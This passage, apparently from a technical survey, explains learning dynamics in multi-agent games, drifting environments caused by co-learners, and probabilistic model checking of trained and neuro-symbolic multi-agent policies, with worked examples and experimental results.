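The robot moves towards the door the intruder prefers, while the intruder moves away from the robot's preferred door. Differentiating shows that the product x(1 − x) · y(1 − y) never changes. This product is 1/16 at the equilibrium and smaller everywhere else, so players who start away from the equilibrium never reach it and instead move around it on a closed curve.

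For example, suppose the robot starts with x = 0.9 and the intruder with y = 0.5:

| Stage | x | y | Probability of catching the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Intruder has moved to the right door | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| Robot is following | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Robot has caught up | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.7 |
| Intruder is turning back | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

The second half of the cycle is the same with the doors swapped. The probability of catching the intruder, averaged over a full cycle, is exactly 0.5, the equilibrium value. But the learners repeatedly violate a requirement that the probability be at least 0.4 every night, even though the equilibrium satisfies it. A robot that chooses each door with probability 0.5 meets this requirement against any intruder.

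Learning in separate steps makes this worse. The closed curves are convex in log-odds coordinates, and each step follows a tangent, so each step ends outside the curve it started on. With a step size of 0.5, the first update lowers y from 0.5 to 0.31 and the product from 0.0225 to 0.0193.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that this kind of cycling is common to a family of learning rules in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the players use different rules within the family. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) studies one remedy, making the reward depend on the policy itself. In matching pennies, a small penalty for uneven choices turns the closed curves into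 spirals towards the equilibrium.

No such remedy is known for games in general. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves that in some games no learning dynamics converge to the Nash equilibria from every starting point. According to *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), seven decades of research have not produced a computationally practical rule that is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in every game. These results concern worst cases, however. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) finds that, among games with many players and relatively few actions each, a simple rule reaches an equilibrium in which no player randomizes in all but a tiny fraction of the games that have one.

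Another approach is to describe where learning ends up instead of assuming that it reaches a Nash equilibrium. It uses a graph with an arrow from each combination of actions to every combination that one player would prefer to switch to. *Swim till You Sink* (2024) explains that a sink equilibrium is a set of combinations that can all reach one another by following arrows, with no arrow leaving the set. Matching pennies has one sink equilibrium, which contains all four combinations. The corridor game has two, and in each of them one robot has the short corridor to itself.

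Sink equilibria suit model checking, because programs such as PRISM already look for sets of states that a Markov chain cannot leave. Whether agents end up in a sink depends on how they learn. The two corridor robots, for example, can get stuck in the slow corridor, which is not a sink. Sink equilibria can be PSPACE-hard to analyse when a game has a compact description.

### Why the environment seems to drift

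From one agent's point of view, the other agents' learning changes the environment. In the shared corridor, the collision probability for robot A is 0.2 times the probability that robot B also takes the short corridor. As B learns, this probability changes even though the building stays the same.

Suppose B is out of service while A makes 1,000 trips through the short corridor without a collision. Hoeffding's inequality then puts A's collision probability between 0 and 0.051 with 99% confidence. When B returns and takes the short corridor, the probability rises to 0.2. If B kept using the corridor, A would need about 3,000 more trips, with about 600 collisions, before its estimate rose above 0.15. If B is a new robot with the same learning rule, it will almost certainly stop using the corridor first, because it has less past experience to outweigh its collisions.

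Any method that assumes fixed probabilities has this problem. The convergence theorem for Q-learning no longer applies, and a Markov chain fitted to old records goes out of date. Albrecht and Stone note that early methods for predicting other agents assumed fixed behavior because tracking changes is difficult. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each player assumes that the other will choose each action as often as it has in the past. If an intruder uses the left door for 100 nights and then always the right, the patrol robot needs another 100 nights to rate the two doors equally likely.

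Weighting recent data more heavily helps an agent adapt faster, but in the patrol game the intruder may be reacting to the same change. Unlike drift from wear or weather, drift caused by another learner can depend on the agent's own actions.

One way to keep a guarantee is to let the other agent do anything. If A follows the corridor robot's rule and B is free to choose, A's highest probability of two collisions is

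1 − 0.8<sup>7</sup> − 7 × 0.2 × 0.8<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.423

B stays away from the short corridor for the first three trips and takes it on the other seven, as in the worst case for a collision probability that can change. This bound holds however B learns, but it is almost twice the 0.217 for two robots with the same rule.

### The size of a joint model

As with a single learner, the modeller can calculate the exact figure by including every learner's memory in the state. The probabilities then stay fixed, and if all the learning rules are known, the result is a Markov chain instead of a game.

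For the two corridor robots, this chain is no larger than for one, because their counts are always equal. In general, the numbers of possible memories multiply. A learner that tries two options up to 100 times has 4,598,126 possible memories, so two such learners have

4,598,126<sup>2</sup> ≈ 2.1 × 10<sup>13</sup>

joint memories, and three have about 10<sup>20</sup>. If two learners each try one option at every step, their totals are always equal, which leaves about 4.7 × 10<sup>11</sup> combinations. Each of these can occur with many different states of the environment.

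For comparison, the largest games that Parker mentions have about 6 million states if they are turn-based and 3 million if they are concurrent, or 2 million when the program computes equilibria. The Bluetooth models had more than 10<sup>10</sup> states, but they were Markov chains, which are easier to analyse than games, and their regular structure allowed compact storage. The memories of two learners may not have such a regular structure.

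Model checking worked for Hao and colleagues' dispersion games because those agents remember very little. For learners with larger memories, simulation is more practical because the number of runs needed does not grow with the number of agents.

### Checking trained agents together

If all the agents have finished learning, their policies are fixed and the model no longer needs the joint memory. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) extends COOL-MC to this case. The model's state records whose turn it is. In each state, the program gets the most probable action from that agent's network and adds only the states this action can lead to. Storm then checks the resulting Markov chain.

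Gross tried this on four games. In a simplified Pokémon battle, two agents choose between attacks and healing. In a version of tic-tac-toe, a player fails to make a mark on 10% of turns. In Coin Collection, three agents gather coins on a 16-square grid and can attack each other. The last is a bandit problem in which up to 100 agents take turns choosing between a safer and a riskier option.

| Game | Agents | Event | Probability | States | Time |
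|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon, 5 health points, no healing | 2 | Agent 1 wins | 0.34 | 213 | 14 s |
| Pokémon, 20 health points | 2 | Agent 1 uses its healing item | 0.65 | 6,720 | 401 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2 | Agent 2 marks three cells in a given order | 1.0 | 18 | 0.5 s |
| Coin Collection | 3 | Agents collide | 0.36 | 199 | 47 s |
| Bandit | 100 | Agent 1 loses | 0 | 100 | 296 s |

The savings are large. With 20 health points, the full Pokémon model, which leaves all choices open, ran out of memory at 31.5 million states. But for a complete battle starting from 100 health points, even the check of the trained policies had not finished after 24 hours.

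The result for 100 agents is less impressive than it looks. The full bandit model has about 100 million states for 23 agents and roughly doubles in size with each additional agent, because any combination of agents may already have lost. The chain produced by the 100 trained agents has only 100 states, presumably because they avoid the risky option and so few outcomes are possible. If the agents took risks, the chain could be far too large to check.

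If agent 2 trains further, agent 1's probability of winning may no longer be 0.34. To allow for this, the designer could fix agent 1's policy and leave agent 2's choices open. The result is an MDP, which gives a bound that holds for every opponent. This MDP will usually be larger than Gross's chain but smaller than the full model.

The designer can also check whether the trained policies form an equilibrium. A model checker holds all other policies fixed, computes the highest reward one agent could get, and compares it with the agent's current reward. Two corridor robots that have settled in the slow corridor fail this test because one could raise its reward over ten trips from 8.5 to 10. If trained agents pass, none can gain by learning further while the others' policies stay fixed. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) studies how hard such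 checks are and reports that almost no theory had existed for probabilistic systems.

### Games with neural perception

The 2022 survey listed reinforcement learning and neuro-symbolic reasoning as missing from its models, and the same research group has since made more progress on the second. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) defines a game in which agents perceive a continuous environment through neural networks. Each agent has finitely many internal states and actions. Its network turns the state of the environment into one of finitely many percepts, such as "the other car is in square 6".

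A network of this kind divides the continuous space into finitely many regions, and all points in a region have the same percept. The program splits these regions further according to where each action leads, then runs value iteration on regions instead of single points.

In the paper's example, two cars share a square area with two parking spots. One car tries to park without a crash and the other tries to crash into it. If the first car sees that its rival is closer to the chosen spot and both are heading there, it switches to the other spot with probability 0.5. The computation took 46 rounds and 3,825 seconds, and ended with 4,096 regions for each choice of parking spot. In one region where a crash is unavoidable, the car delays it because discounting reduces the penalty for a later crash.

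The networks in this model are fixed, and the agents do not learn during play. Yan and colleagues look for the best policies under fixed perception and rules. They assume each agent's decisions can depend on the full state, so they do not address the harder problem of acting on incomplete information. *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) extends the model to equilibria over a limited number of steps, again with fixed networks.

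A small learner would fit into such a game, since an agent's internal state could store the corridor robot's counts. Storing a learning network's weights would bring back the problem of size, and each change to the perception network would also change the regions.

### Learning the game from data

The transition probabilities of a game may also be unknown. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) deals with games whose probabilities lie in given sets. A later paper, *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026), estimates these sets from data. Its program explores a two-player game until the estimates are accurate enough, then looks for policies that are close to an equilibrium under all the transition probabilities still possible. With the chosen confidence, it either returns a near-equilibrium or correctly reports that no exact equilibrium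 exists among memoryless policies.

The designer must know which transitions are possible, and a single learner must control both players while the program collects data. Using a single learner removes the drift, because neither player adapts independently of the other.

Even small games need a lot of data. A game with four states and a limit of three steps took 5.9 million simulated runs. On a harder game, in which the players must coordinate for a delayed reward, the program needed 43 million runs, compared with 730 million for random exploration. In the experiments, the number of runs grew with nearly the fourth power of the number of steps, so doubling the number of steps would require about 15 times as many runs.

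He and Parker distinguish their guarantee, which covers the policies the program returns at the end, from regret bounds, which cover performance throughout learning. Neither replaces a limit on accidents during learning. The program would have to send both corridor robots into the short corridor repeatedly to estimate how often they collide.
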